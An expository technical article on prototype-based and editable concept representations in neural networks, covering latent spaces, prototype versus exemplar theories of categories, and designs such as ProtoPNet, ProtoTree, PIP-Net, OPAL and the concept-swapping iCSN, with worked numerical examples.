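# Prototype-based and editable concept representations in neural networks

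## Concepts, latent spaces and prototypes

A prototype-based concept representation stores a visual concept, such as the colour blue or the beak of a bird, inside a neural network as a reference point that a person can examine and change. The network compares each new image, or each part of it, with its reference points and works out its answer from the matches. Ordinary neural networks instead turn an image into long lists of numbers, none of which has an assigned meaning, so a developer who suspects that such a network relies on the wrong feature has no obvious place to find or remove it.

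Almost all research on the subject uses images, many of them artificial scenes of coloured shapes. The term "prototype" comes from psychology, where researchers have argued since the 1970s about how people store categories such as *bird* or *blue*. The networks differ in what their prototypes represent. Part-prototype networks, for example, store pieces of training photographs, while other designs store values of properties such as colour and size.

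### From an image to a point

A 64 × 64 pixel picture of a large blue triangle has three colour values per pixel, making 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. The encoder, the first part of the network, turns these into a much shorter list, such as 32 numbers beginning 0.82, −1.37, 0.05 (invented values). This list is the picture's encoding. Just as two numbers give a place on a map, the 32 numbers give a point in a 32-dimensional space. This space, where all the encodings lie, is called the latent space. In an autoencoder, a common design, a second part called the decoder turns the point back into a picture, and training adjusts both parts until the new picture resembles the original.

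Nobody can read "blue" off the list of coordinates, as an example with just two shows. Suppose a plain encoder outputs b, which measures how blue the object is, and t, which measures how triangular it is. A mixing encoder outputs b + t and b − t instead. Its decoder can recover b by adding the two numbers and halving the result, and t by subtracting and halving, so it reconstructs the picture just as well. Training on reconstruction alone therefore does not favor the plain encoder. But in the mixing encoder, a first coordinate of 1 could mean a blue circle (1 + 0) or a yellow triangle (0 + 1). With 32 coordinates and many properties, the mixture can be far more complicated. *Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021) likewise argues that people cannot understand the continuous latent spaces of image generators without extra techniques for interpreting them.

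Replacing b and t with b + t and b − t multiplies every distance by √2, so each point keeps its nearest neighbours. This is one reason to describe an encoding by its nearness to reference points. However, a mixture that stretches some directions more than others can change which points are neighbours.

Information can be present in an encoding without being legible. Researchers test for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on encodings with known labels such as *blue*. The probe chooses a label from a weighted sum of the coordinates. On the mixing encoder, giving each coordinate a weight of one half recovers b perfectly. High probe accuracy therefore shows that someone who already has labels can extract the colour, but not that a person could find it by looking at the numbers. Under the heading of linear probing, Stammer and colleagues report results for logistic regression,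 which fits this description, and for decision trees, which test one coordinate at a time and so depend more on how the encoder has arranged the coordinates.

### Concepts, attributes and prototypes

The psychologist E. James Archer defined a concept as "the label of a set of things that have something in common". *Interactive Disentanglement* cites his definition, as does *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), which describes a system that finds concepts in unlabelled images. A concept can describe a whole image (a park), an object in it (a bird) or a property of that object (blue). An attribute is a kind of property, such as colour, whose values are concepts, such as blue. The triangle picture falls under three concepts, *large*, *blue* and *triangle*, which belong to the attributes size, colour and shape. Some papers call an attribute a superordinate concept.

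A prototype is a stored point in latent space that represents a concept. The network compares new encodings with it. If the input is a blue triangle, the part of its encoding that represents colour might lie at a distance of 0.3 from the prototype for blue, 2.1 from the one for green and 2.8 from the one for red. The network converts these distances into scores called activations, which are higher for closer prototypes.

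If the network then keeps only the identity of the best match, it replaces a continuous encoding, whose numbers can take any value in a range, with a discrete one, which takes one of a fixed set of values. The discrete encoding is much smaller. *Neural Concept Binder* compares 2,048 continuous numbers with at most 16 discrete symbols. The discrete encoding also discards detail by design. Navy and sky blue receive the same symbol, so no later step can tell them apart.

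In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) distinguish concepts from prototypes differently. They reserve "concept" for what a person specifies in advance, such as a red bill, and "prototype" for what a network derives without such instructions. A prototype derived this way may not match any idea a person has. They ask that a prototype correspond to something a person can recognise, differ in meaning from the other prototypes, stay the same when the object is larger, shifted or rotated, and be relevant to the task.

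### Typical cases and stored cases

Early psychological theories of categories held that people learn rules or definitions. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues challenged this by showing that natural categories lack defining features and that their members instead share overlapping resemblances, as members of a family do. Some of the early evidence came from colour. Some blues are better examples of blue than others, and *RUBubbles as a novel tool to study categorization learning* notes that the best examples of colours are similar across languages. Prototype theories explain why some examples are better than others by proposing that people store a central case and judge new things by their similarity to it.

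Critics answered that the same behaviour could come from stored examples alone. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* recounts the exchange over a famous finding by Posner and Keele, that people respond more strongly to the average of a category, which they have never seen, than to any member they have seen. Hintzman then reproduced the effect with a formal model that stored only exemplars, the individual examples of a category. The average matches no stored example exactly, but it resembles all of them fairly closely, and these similarities add up to a strong response.

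Prototype and exemplar accounts can still classify the same item differently. Suppose category A has members at positions 0 and 10 on some scale, and category B has members at 7 and 8. Their averages are 5 and 7.5. A prototype rule puts a new item at 10 in B, because the item is closer to B's average. An exemplar rule adds up the item's similarity to every member of each category. If similarity is e^(−distance), A scores about 1.00 and B about 0.19, so the item goes in A, which already has a member at 10.

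Laboratory studies with simple stimuli have largely favoured exemplar models. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, compared prototype and exemplar models on 511,400 human judgments of 10,000 small photographs, using the latent spaces of neural networks to measure similarity. The simple prototype models did about as well as the exemplar models. People may well use both prototypes and exemplars. Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, taught volunteers two species of cartoon animal. During learning, the volunteers classified the training animals more accurately than new animals equally far from the prototype (83% against 77%), which a pure prototype account does not predict, and brain scans showed signs of both kinds of memory. By the final test, a prototype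 model fitted 66% of the volunteers best. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, the prototype model fitted about 58% of 71 learners best, and the exemplar model about 20%.

Network designers face the same choice for practical reasons. A single prototype gives a person one thing to inspect and change. A set of exemplars keeps the unusual cases that an average loses, and each exemplar is an actual example that a person can view. *Neural Concept Binder* can store either kind.

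### Class means and codebook vectors

Machine-learning papers use the word "prototype" for points obtained in quite different ways. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) describes classifiers that must handle new classes from a handful of examples. There, a class's prototype is the mean of its encoded examples, c = (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n, where f is the encoder and x₁, …, xₙ are the n labelled examples. The classifier assigns a new image to the class whose prototype is nearest to the image's encoding. If the measure is squared distance, using the mean is justified because it is the point with the smallest total distance to the encoded examples.

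Snell and colleagues compared their method, which uses class means, with matching networks, which compare a new image with every stored example and so resemble the exemplar account. On a benchmark of small photographs with five candidate classes and five examples of each, class means reached 68.2% accuracy and matching networks 51.1%. Averaging does not explain the whole gap. With one example per class, the mean is that example and the two methods are equivalent in principle, but class means still scored 49.4% and matching networks 43.4%. The methods also differed in their distance measure and the make-up of their training rounds.

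One way to define a prototype is as the mean of a class's examples. Its meaning then comes entirely from the labels, it shifts whenever the examples change, and it may not match any real image. In other designs, the prototype is a vector learned along with the rest of the network.

Codebook vectors are learned without labels, so they need not correspond to human concepts. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder whose decoder receives only vectors from a fixed-size list, the codebook. The network replaces each encoder output with the nearest codebook vector. Training moves that vector towards the outputs it replaces, moves the outputs towards the vector, and reduces the error of the reconstructed image. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes the goal as making each vector summarise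 a cluster of encoder outputs. A photograph of 128 × 128 pixels becomes a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 entries, each chosen from 512 vectors. A blue triangle in the photograph would therefore be spread over many entries, none of which need represent "blue" or "triangle".

*Unsupervised acoustic unit discovery for speech synthesis using discrete latent-variable neural networks* (2019) nevertheless calls such entries "prototype" vectors. The term is geometrically accurate, since they are stored points that the network compares with new encodings, but they have no guaranteed link to a concept. *Neural Concept Binder* accordingly rates the VQ-VAE as neither inspectable nor revisable. Human categories can still emerge by chance or from the structure of the data, and van den Oord and colleagues report that their model learned phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, without labels.

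A turquoise triangle shows how these representations differ. Its continuous encoding lies somewhere between those of blue and green objects. Suppose it is 1.0 from the blue prototype and 1.2 from the green one. If the network scores each by e raised to minus the distance and scales the scores to add up to one, blue receives 55%. Dividing the distances by 0.1 beforehand raises that to 88%, and keeping only the best match assigns the triangle entirely to blue. The result depends on how many turquoise objects are stored under each name if the network uses stored exemplars, and on which shades someone happened to label if it uses class means. A VQ-VAE might assign turquoise patches and grey-green shadows the same vector. Archer's definition does not determine whether turquoise is blue or green, and human judgment may not either. Battleday and colleagues collected about 50 judgments for each photograph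 and found broad agreement on most but division on some. Somebody has to decide where a hard border between blue and green lies, and a person who needs turquoise as a separate colour will want to add a prototype for it.

### Inspection, revision and intervention

To add that prototype, a person must be able to inspect and revise the existing ones. Inspection means finding out what a stored concept stands for by looking at examples that match it, images the decoder generates from it, or comparisons with other concepts. Revision means making a lasting change to the stored concepts or to how the model uses them.

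*Neural Concept Binder* lets people revise stored concepts. For example, if a person notices that the store contains two concepts for purple, they can merge them, and the system replaces one concept's symbol with the other's in the stored entries. Purple objects that used to receive two different symbols then receive the same one. The encoder and the stored points do not change.

An intervention changes the concepts that the model has predicted for one image without changing the model, so later images are processed as before. The same system can replace the part of one object's encoding that carries colour with a stored encoding of another colour, such as red. The decoder then draws the scene as it would look if that object were red.

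Papers use "intervention" and "revision" inconsistently. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) uses "intervening" to describe retraining a model with corrections, which is a revision. An intervention can repair one answer or test what a concept does, but a recurring fault needs a revision. Because a revision affects every later image, a user's mistake, such as carelessly merging blue and purple, would do lasting damage.

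### Confounders and the CLEVR-Hans scenes

Most of this work tries to correct faults caused by confounders, which are features that go with the right answer in the training data but not in general. A standard demonstration uses coloured handwritten digits, with one colour for each digit in the training images and a different assignment in the test images. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer and colleagues report that a simple image network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only 23% on the test images. The network had learned the colours, and a heat map, which marks the pixels that most affected the answer, was of little help in revealing this. When the network mistook a zero for a nine, the map highlighted the zero but could not show that the network was using its colour instead of its shape.

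For harder cases, researchers use CLEVR, a collection of 100,000 computer-rendered scenes that Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built to test visual reasoning. Each scene contains three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours, which makes 96 possible combinations. The generating program records every property of every object, so researchers can check exactly what a network has recognised. Johnson and colleagues warn that accuracy on CLEVR is not an end in itself, since a system with hand-coded knowledge of these scenes might do well on it and fail on real images. The same warning applies to much of the evidence about prototypes of attributes.

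Stammer and colleagues adapted these scenes into CLEVR-Hans, a dataset in which a network must classify whole scenes and some classes have a misleading colour or material. The smaller version has three classes, each with 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images.

| What defines the class | Training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey | The large cube has a random colour |
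| A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | The small sphere is metal or rubber |
| A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | No confounder | No confounder |

The validation images share the confounders, so a network that relies on these confounders scores well on validation but worse on the test. A standard image network scored 99.55% on the validation images and 70.34% on the test images. The grey cube caused most of this drop, while the metal sphere apparently caused little. On a larger version of the dataset with seven classes, four of them confounded, accuracy fell from 96.09% to 84.50%.

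In the same experiment, a simulated user tried to correct the network by supplying exact outlines of the objects that mattered, and training penalised the network when its heat maps differed from them. The heat maps improved, but test accuracy on the three-class version rose only to 70.77%. Outlines mark whole objects, so the user could not rule out the colour grey without also ruling out the cube. The same feedback helped more on the seven-class version, raising accuracy to 89.26%.

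## Prototypes of image parts learned from class labels

To correct a network, a person needs to know what it matched an image against, which a heat map does not show. A prototype can show this if it can be turned back into a picture. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) does this with an autoencoder. The prototypes are points in the autoencoder's latent space, so the decoder can turn them into pictures just as it does with encodings of real images.

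### Prototypes of whole images

Li and colleagues' encoder compresses each image of a handwritten digit from 784 pixel values to 40 numbers. The network has 15 prototypes, which start at random positions in this 40-dimensional space. It computes the squared distance from each new digit to every prototype. For each class, it then multiplies these distances by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. The most important weights are negative. For example, the prototype that looks like an eight has a weight of −20.45 for the class 8, so the score for that class falls as an image's distance from the prototype increases.

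Training reduces classification errors, the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, and the distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype. Li and colleagues tested the two distance terms on a network that classified computer-rendered cars by viewing angle. Without the term that pulls prototypes towards training images, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. When the term that pulls training images towards prototypes was removed instead, some prototypes were nearly alike and no prototype covered parts of the data.

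The labels also influence what a prototype leaves out. All the car prototypes had the same average colour, because colour does not help identify the car's angle. A prototype's picture also does not fully show how the network uses it. One digit prototype looks like a 2, but its strongest negative weights are for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14), ahead of 2 (−2.69). Li and colleagues point out that the shape would look like a 7 with its tail hidden, or an 8 with two of its ends joined. Deleting it as a redundant 2 would mainly affect the scores for 7 and 8.

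A prototype of a whole image cannot represent a bird's beak separately from the branch the bird sits on. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, add that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural photographs. Their own network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder, and each of its prototypes represents part of an image.

### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

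Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species, labeled only by species, with no marking of parts such as beaks or wings. The encoder turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 encodings, one for each patch about 32 pixels across. Each encoding is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. A prototype is a list of the same length, so the network can measure its distance to the encoding of any patch. With ten prototypes per species, the network has 2,000 prototypes and computes 98,000 distances for each photograph.

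It converts each squared distance d² into an activation:

activation = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The activation falls towards zero as the distance grows. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when a patch coincides with the prototype. It also caps the activation at log(1/ε), which is about 9.21 if ε is 0.0001.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 activations, which measures how closely the best-matching patch of the photograph resembles the prototype. Two matching wings count no more than one. The position of the match does not affect the score, although the network can still mark that position on the photograph. In one illustration, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

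The network then computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Suppose there are only two species, A and B, with two prototypes each. The names "head" and "wing" are for the reader's convenience, and the network doesn't store them.

| Prototype | Squared distance to the nearest patch | Activation (ε = 0.0001) |
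|---|---|---|
| Head of A | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Wing of A | 1 | 0.69 |
| Head of B | 4 | 0.22 |
| Wing of B | 4 | 0.22 |

Class A scores 4.61 + 0.69 − 0.5 × (0.22 + 0.22), or about 5.08. Class B scores 0.22 + 0.22 − 0.5 × (4.61 + 0.69), or about −2.20. The softmax function, which raises e to each score and scales the results to add up to one, gives A a probability of 99.9%. The head contributes almost seven times as much as the wing, so one very close match can decide the answer.

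### What the training losses prevent

While the class weights stay fixed, training adjusts the encoder and the prototypes to reduce a sum of three terms:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × clustering cost + λ₂ × separation cost

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it penalises wrong answers, especially confident ones. In the example, it is about 0.0007 if the bird belongs to A and 7.28 if it belongs to B.

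The clustering cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of the image's own class, averaged over the training images. The example image, if it belongs to A, contributes 0.01. This term prevents an image from lying far from every prototype of its own class. But it counts only the closest prototype, so A's wing prototype, at a squared distance of 1, adds nothing. Li and colleagues used a term that pulled every prototype towards a training image. ProtoPNet does this in a later step instead.

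The separation cost is the negative of the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of a different class, averaged over the images. The example image contributes −4, and a larger distance would lower the loss. The term prevents a prototype of one species from learning a feature that other species also have. The negative class weights have a similar effect because they lower the correct class's score when a patch resembles another species' prototype.

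### Projection onto real patches

After this stage a prototype is still only a list of numbers, which nobody can turn into an image without a decoder. Chen and colleagues therefore project each prototype, replacing it with the nearest encoding of any patch in the training photographs of its class. That patch can then serve as the prototype's picture. In the terms of the psychological debate, projection turns a learned representative into an exemplar.

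To cut out the picture, the program runs the source photograph through the network and enlarges the prototype's 7 × 7 activation map to the size of the photograph. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest values. The encoder may also have used pixels outside this rectangle, so the crop may not show everything the prototype responds to.

Projection can change the scores. If it doubles the distance between A's head prototype and the test bird's nearest patch from 0.1 to 0.2, the activation falls from 4.61 to 3.26. The score for A then falls from 5.08 to 3.73 and the score for B rises from −2.20 to −1.53, so A still wins. Chen and colleagues prove that projection cannot change a correct answer if the prototypes move little enough and the correct class leads by enough. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is about 14 to 16 points. A single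 strong match in their examples adds only about 4 to 6 points, so the guarantee covers only images where the correct class leads by a wide margin.

The last stage of training adjusts only the class weights, keeping the encoder and prototypes fixed. A penalty pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this is species B because it does not look like species A". If these weights are exactly zero, each class score depends only on that class's own prototypes, and the scores in the example become 5.30 and 0.45. The finished network was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same encoder without prototypes.

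### Sharing prototypes and shortening explanations

Because ProtoPNet gives every class its own prototypes, the number of prototypes grows with the number of classes, and similar features need separate prototypes. The prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler both have yellow feathers, but the separation cost discourages a prototype for one from matching the other. ProtoPool, introduced in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021), lets classes share prototypes. Each species uses up to ten prototypes from a common pool of 202. An earlier method, ProtoPShare, merged similar prototypes, but it needed a fully trained ProtoPNet first.

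Training adjusts a network in small steps, so it cannot directly learn an all-or-nothing choice of prototype. ProtoPool starts each place with an almost even mixture of the prototypes in the pool, each with a share of about 0.005. The Gumbel-softmax function adds random noise to the scores behind these shares and divides them by a temperature. At a low temperature, one prototype gets nearly the whole share. An extra loss penalises overlap between the mixtures of a class, so that the class does not fill several places with the same prototype. For each prototype, projection then searches the training patches of all the classes that share it. Editing a shared prototype therefore changes all of those classes.

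ProtoPool also changes how a prototype's activation is calculated. In ProtoPNet, a prototype of plain sky can score highly because it matches nearly every patch. Rymarczyk and colleagues subtract the average activation over all patches from the maximum, so a prototype that matches every patch equally scores zero. One prototype of striped wings had a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, which gives a score of 5.58.

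Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, count 2,000 comparisons behind every ProtoPNet answer. Their ProtoTree shortens the explanation by placing one prototype at each branching point of a decision tree. If the image patch nearest to the prototype lies at distance d, a share e^(−d) of the image's weight goes right, meaning the part is present, and the rest goes left. Each end point, or leaf, holds a probability for every species. The network multiplies the shares along the path to each leaf and uses the products as weights to average the leaves' probabilities.

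In one example from Nauta and colleagues, a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye identify a scarlet tanager. If the distances to these three prototypes are 0.1, 0.2 and 2, the shares along the path are 0.90 for the chest, 0.82 for the wing and 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 for the missing stripe, so about 64% of the weight reaches that leaf. After training, they prune leaves that barely favour any species and replace each prototype with its nearest training patch. About 200 prototypes remain, and an image that follows a single path is compared with eight of them on average. When the tree makes a mistake, a person can follow the path and find the branch that went wrong.

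Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a path can consist entirely of absences. A tree might classify a bird as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings, which is also true of many other species. Absences still help distinguish the few species that remain late in a path, and they let the tree use fewer prototypes. But a path made only of absences has no matching patch for a person to look at, which is how they would check a claim that a feature is present.

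### Patch agreement and sparse scores

ProtoTree and ProtoPool both measure the distance between a patch and a stored point in latent space, but patches that are close together there may not look alike to a person. PIP-Net (2023) tries to make closeness in latent space match visual similarity by training the encoder before learning the classes. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes this first stage as contrastive pretraining, which typically trains a network to encode two altered copies of an image alike, while another loss term keeps the encodings from all becoming the same. In PIP-Net, the aim is for the same part of a beak to match the same prototype in both copies.

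The network has no separate list of prototype points. As *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains, each coordinate of the patch encodings serves as a prototype. A softmax at every patch makes the coordinates compete, so that one of them tends to take nearly the whole share. The network then keeps each coordinate's highest value anywhere in the image. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which applies PIP-Net to chest X-rays with 768 prototypes, gives the final step as follows:

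score for class c = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₇₆₈s₇₆₈, with no weight below zero

Here s₁ is the highest value of prototype 1, and w₁ is its weight for class c. A prototype can only add evidence for a class. Training also pushes most weights to zero, which leaves each class with few prototypes. The same prototype can have positive weights for several classes, so PIP-Net shares prototypes without ProtoPool's places.

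### Fixing the encoder or fixing the prototypes

Most of these networks use convolutional encoders, which build a patch's encoding from nearby pixels. Vision transformers instead let every patch exchange information with all the others. ProtoViT (2024) extends ProtoPNet's approach to vision transformers, according to *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026). *ProtoQuant* lists ProtoViT as a method whose prototypes correspond to real training patches, but which must retrain the encoder.

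Retraining the encoder shifts the patch encodings with every update, so the prototypes have to keep following them. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) call this the "moving target" problem in *OPAL*. ProtoQuant avoids it by freezing the encoder and learning only the prototypes, while OPAL fixes the prototypes and trains the encoder to fit them.

ProtoQuant starts with a pretrained encoder and adds a codebook like the one in the VQ-VAE, with about ten vectors per class as a rule of thumb. It assigns each patch encoding to the codebook vector with the highest cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Training then moves the codebook vectors to reduce the average squared distance between patch encodings and their assigned vectors. This training uses no class labels, although Janusz and colleagues use classification accuracy to monitor the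 result.

Labels are first used in a second stage, which learns the class weights. The network computes the cosine similarity between every patch and every codebook vector, applies a softmax across the vectors, keeps each vector's highest value and adds up these values with non-negative weights, much as PIP-Net does. A temperature α of 0.1 controls how strongly the vectors compete in the softmax. The main text multiplies the similarities by α, but according to the appendix, smaller values of α make the softmax sharper, which fits dividing by α. For a patch with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two vectors, division makes the softmax value of the better match about 20 times that of the other, while multiplication makes it only 3% larger.

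Janusz and colleagues show each vector through its nearest training patches and describe the vectors as grounded in the training data. The link to the data is looser than in ProtoPNet, because training draws each vector towards the mean of its patches and no later step projects it onto a real patch. The evidence for a class can also be spread across many vectors. On the bird photographs, a codebook of 3,000 vectors gave 87.76% accuracy, but this fell to 67.21% when each species could use only its ten most heavily weighted vectors. An explanation that lists ten vectors from the original model would therefore leave out much of what the model relies on. Fine-tuning the pruned model brought accuracy back to 86.07%.

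OPAL gives each species five prototypes, each of which is a separate axis of a 1,000-dimensional space, so all the prototypes are at right angles to one another. A small extra layer turns every patch encoding into 1,000 numbers, one per prototype. As in PIP-Net, OPAL applies a softmax across these numbers at each patch, then keeps each prototype's highest value over all patches. It then scales the resulting vector to length one.

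The network compares the resulting list z with a fixed anchor for each class, a vector of length one that has equal values on the class's own prototypes and zeros elsewhere. The score for a class is minus the distance between z and its anchor. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, with two prototypes each, and z is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). The anchor of class A is about (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), at a distance of 0.14 from z, and the anchor of class B is about (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), at a distance of 1.41. If all the evidence came from A's first prototype, z would be (1, 0, 0, 0) and its distance to A's anchor would rise to 0.77. OPAL therefore gives the correct class a higher score when the evidence comes from several of its prototypes.

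A class's prototypes could still all respond to the same spot, such as the bird's head. Competition discourages this, because five prototypes that share one patch equally can reach at most 0.2 each, while each could approach 1 on a patch of its own. Carretero and colleagues measured the overlap on a scale from 0, when a class's prototypes all peak in different places, to 100, when they all peak in the same place. The overlap on the birds averaged 77.3 without competition and 1.7 with it.

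OPAL trains with cross-entropy as its only loss and needs no projection. To explain an answer, it marks the patch where each of the winning class's five prototypes had its highest value. With ten prototypes per class, some marked background or other uninformative areas. Two yellow species cannot share a prototype for yellow feathers in OPAL, a problem that ProtoPool was designed to solve.

The designs leave a person with different numbers of prototypes to look through:

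| Design | Prototypes for 200 bird species | Can classes share one? | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | No | The training patch that replaced it |
| ProtoPool | 202 | Yes | The training patch that replaced it |
| ProtoTree | About 200 | Yes | The training patch that replaced it |
| PIP-Net | Up to one per coordinate of the encoding | Yes | The regions that match best |
| ProtoQuant | About 2,000 by the rule of thumb | Yes | The nearest training patches |
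| OPAL | 1,000 | No | The regions that match best |

### Prototypes without an assigned concept

None of these designs specifies which concept a prototype should represent. Training on class labels requires only that the prototypes together tell the species apart, and quite different sets can do that. When Carretero and colleagues removed both the competition and the step that keeps the highest value, OPAL's accuracy on the birds fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but a measure of how consistently each prototype landed on the same annotated body part fell from 50.5 to 40.3. Training for accuracy alone therefore does little to favor the more consistent set.

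*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but the third depends on training. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), PIP-Net users often encounter prototypes that don't correspond to a clear concept.

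Even a clear picture can be ambiguous. A patch of yellow wing could represent yellow, wings, the texture of feathers or all of these together. Rymarczyk and colleagues give some of their prototypes names such as "yellow feathers", but they took these names from the dataset's annotations after training, and the network does not use them. To change how the network treats yellow, someone would first have to work out which prototypes respond to that colour, and many of those would also respond to a particular part of a particular bird.

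## Prototypes of attributes learned from paired images

That search would be much shorter if the network kept its colour prototypes in a separate list. Stammer and colleagues' *Interactive Disentanglement* introduces the interactive Concept Swapping Network (iCSN), which has a separate list of prototypes, or codebook, for each attribute. One codebook holds colours, another shapes and a third sizes. The network learns from pairs of images and a note of which attributes match, so nobody has to name a colour or shape during training.

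### From an image to eighteen activations

The iCSN is an autoencoder with an extra stage in the middle. Its encoder turns a picture of a single object into 512 numbers, which may mix colour, shape and size in any way. Three single-layer read-out encoders then each compute a list of 128 numbers from these 512. One list is meant to depend only on colour, another only on shape and the third only on size.

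Each codebook has six prototype slots. A slot contains 128 numbers, which start at random values and change during training. The network compares the colour read-out, φ, with the six slots of the colour codebook, p₁ to p₆. It uses the dot product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. A softmax turns the six products into scores:

sₖ = e^(φ·pₖ/√128) / (e^(φ·p₁/√128) + … + e^(φ·p₆/√128))

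Dividing by √128, or about 11.3, offsets the tendency of dot products to grow with the length of the lists. Another softmax then sharpens the scores into activations:

activationₖ = e^(sₖ/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(s₆/τ))

A lower temperature τ favours the highest score, as in ProtoPool. With three slots instead of six, and scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rounded activations are:

| Temperature τ | Slot with score 0.6 | Slot with score 0.3 | Slot with score 0.1 |
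|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Stammer and colleagues lowered τ from 2 to 0.00001 over 8,000 passes through the training data. At the start, every slot has a noticeable activation, so training can still change what each slot represents. By the end, a slot whose score is 0.0001 higher than the others gets more than 99.9% of the activation. Lowering τ too early sometimes left the network with a poor arrangement of concepts.

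The decoder receives only the 18 activations, six for each attribute, and not the 512 numbers or the prototypes. By the end of training, the code for a large blue triangle is close to three ones and fifteen zeros. A navy triangle and a sky-blue triangle of the same size can then have identical codes, so the decoder has to draw the same picture for both. As with the class means of few-shot classifiers, the average gives the smallest squared error. If the two shades have brightness 0.3 and 0.7, the decoder minimizes its error by drawing 0.5, a typical blue.

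A person can inspect a slot by looking at such pictures or at groups of real images that activate it. However, the decoder cannot draw blue alone, because it also needs activations for shape and size. To see that a slot stands for blue, a person has to compare several pictures that combine it with different shapes and sizes.

### What swapping removes from a code

Suppose a training pair consists of a large blue triangle and a small blue circle, with a note that they share a colour. Before decoding, the network exchanges their colour codes, the six activations from the colour codebook:

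| Source of the colour code | Source of the shape and size codes | Picture the decoder must draw |
|---|---|---|
| Small blue circle | Large blue triangle | Large blue triangle |
| Large blue triangle | Small blue circle | Small blue circle |

The only loss is the squared difference between each original image and its reconstruction, summed over each pair and averaged over pairs. If the decoder also relied on the colour code for shape, it would draw a circle in place of the triangle, and the loss would rise. The two objects share only the colour blue, so the circle's colour code can help draw the triangle only by supplying that colour. Training therefore discourages the decoder from using the colour code for anything but colour.

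Pairs that share a colour would not be enough to confine colour to the colour code, because the network could also store it in the shape code, which stays in place when the colour codes are swapped. Pairs that share a shape but differ in colour penalise this, since swapping their shape codes would then produce the wrong colours. Pairs that share a size but differ in colour likewise penalise storing colour in the size code. With pairs for all three attributes, only the colour code can hold information about colour.

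Pairs for every attribute also prevent a less obvious fault, in which the meaning of one attribute's code depends on another attribute. For example, if the only pairs are ones that share a colour, the decoder could draw shape slot 1 as a triangle when the object is blue and as a circle when it is red, with slot 2 the other way round. Exchanging colour codes between two objects of the same colour would cause no error, but changing the colour slot from blue to red would turn a triangle into a circle. Pairing a blue triangle with a red triangle exposes the problem, because exchanging their shape codes gives two circles.

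Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, call this kind of training data "match pairing" and distinguish two properties it might produce. The colour part of a code is consistent if the object's colour stays the same whenever that part does. It is restricted if changing it affects nothing except colour. The decoder in the last example is consistent for colour but not restricted. They prove that training on pairs that share one attribute guarantees that the attribute's part of the code is consistent, but not that it is restricted. They also prove that if the parts for every attribute are consistent, they are all restricted too.

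Their proof concerns models that learn to generate pairs with the same distribution as the training pairs. It does not cover a network that swaps codes and reconstructs images, so the evidence that the iCSN works is experimental. Shu and colleagues also trained 864 models on rendered three-dimensional shapes, with supervision aimed at only one of the two properties for a single attribute. The two properties were still strongly correlated, which they attribute to built-in tendencies of the models. A network can therefore separate attributes in practice even when its supervision does not guarantee that it will.

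Swapping does not stop the network from using one colour slot for blue triangles and another for blue circles, because the loss stays the same as long as the decoder draws the same blue for both. This probably explains why Stammer and colleagues found that an iCSN can spread one colour over several slots.

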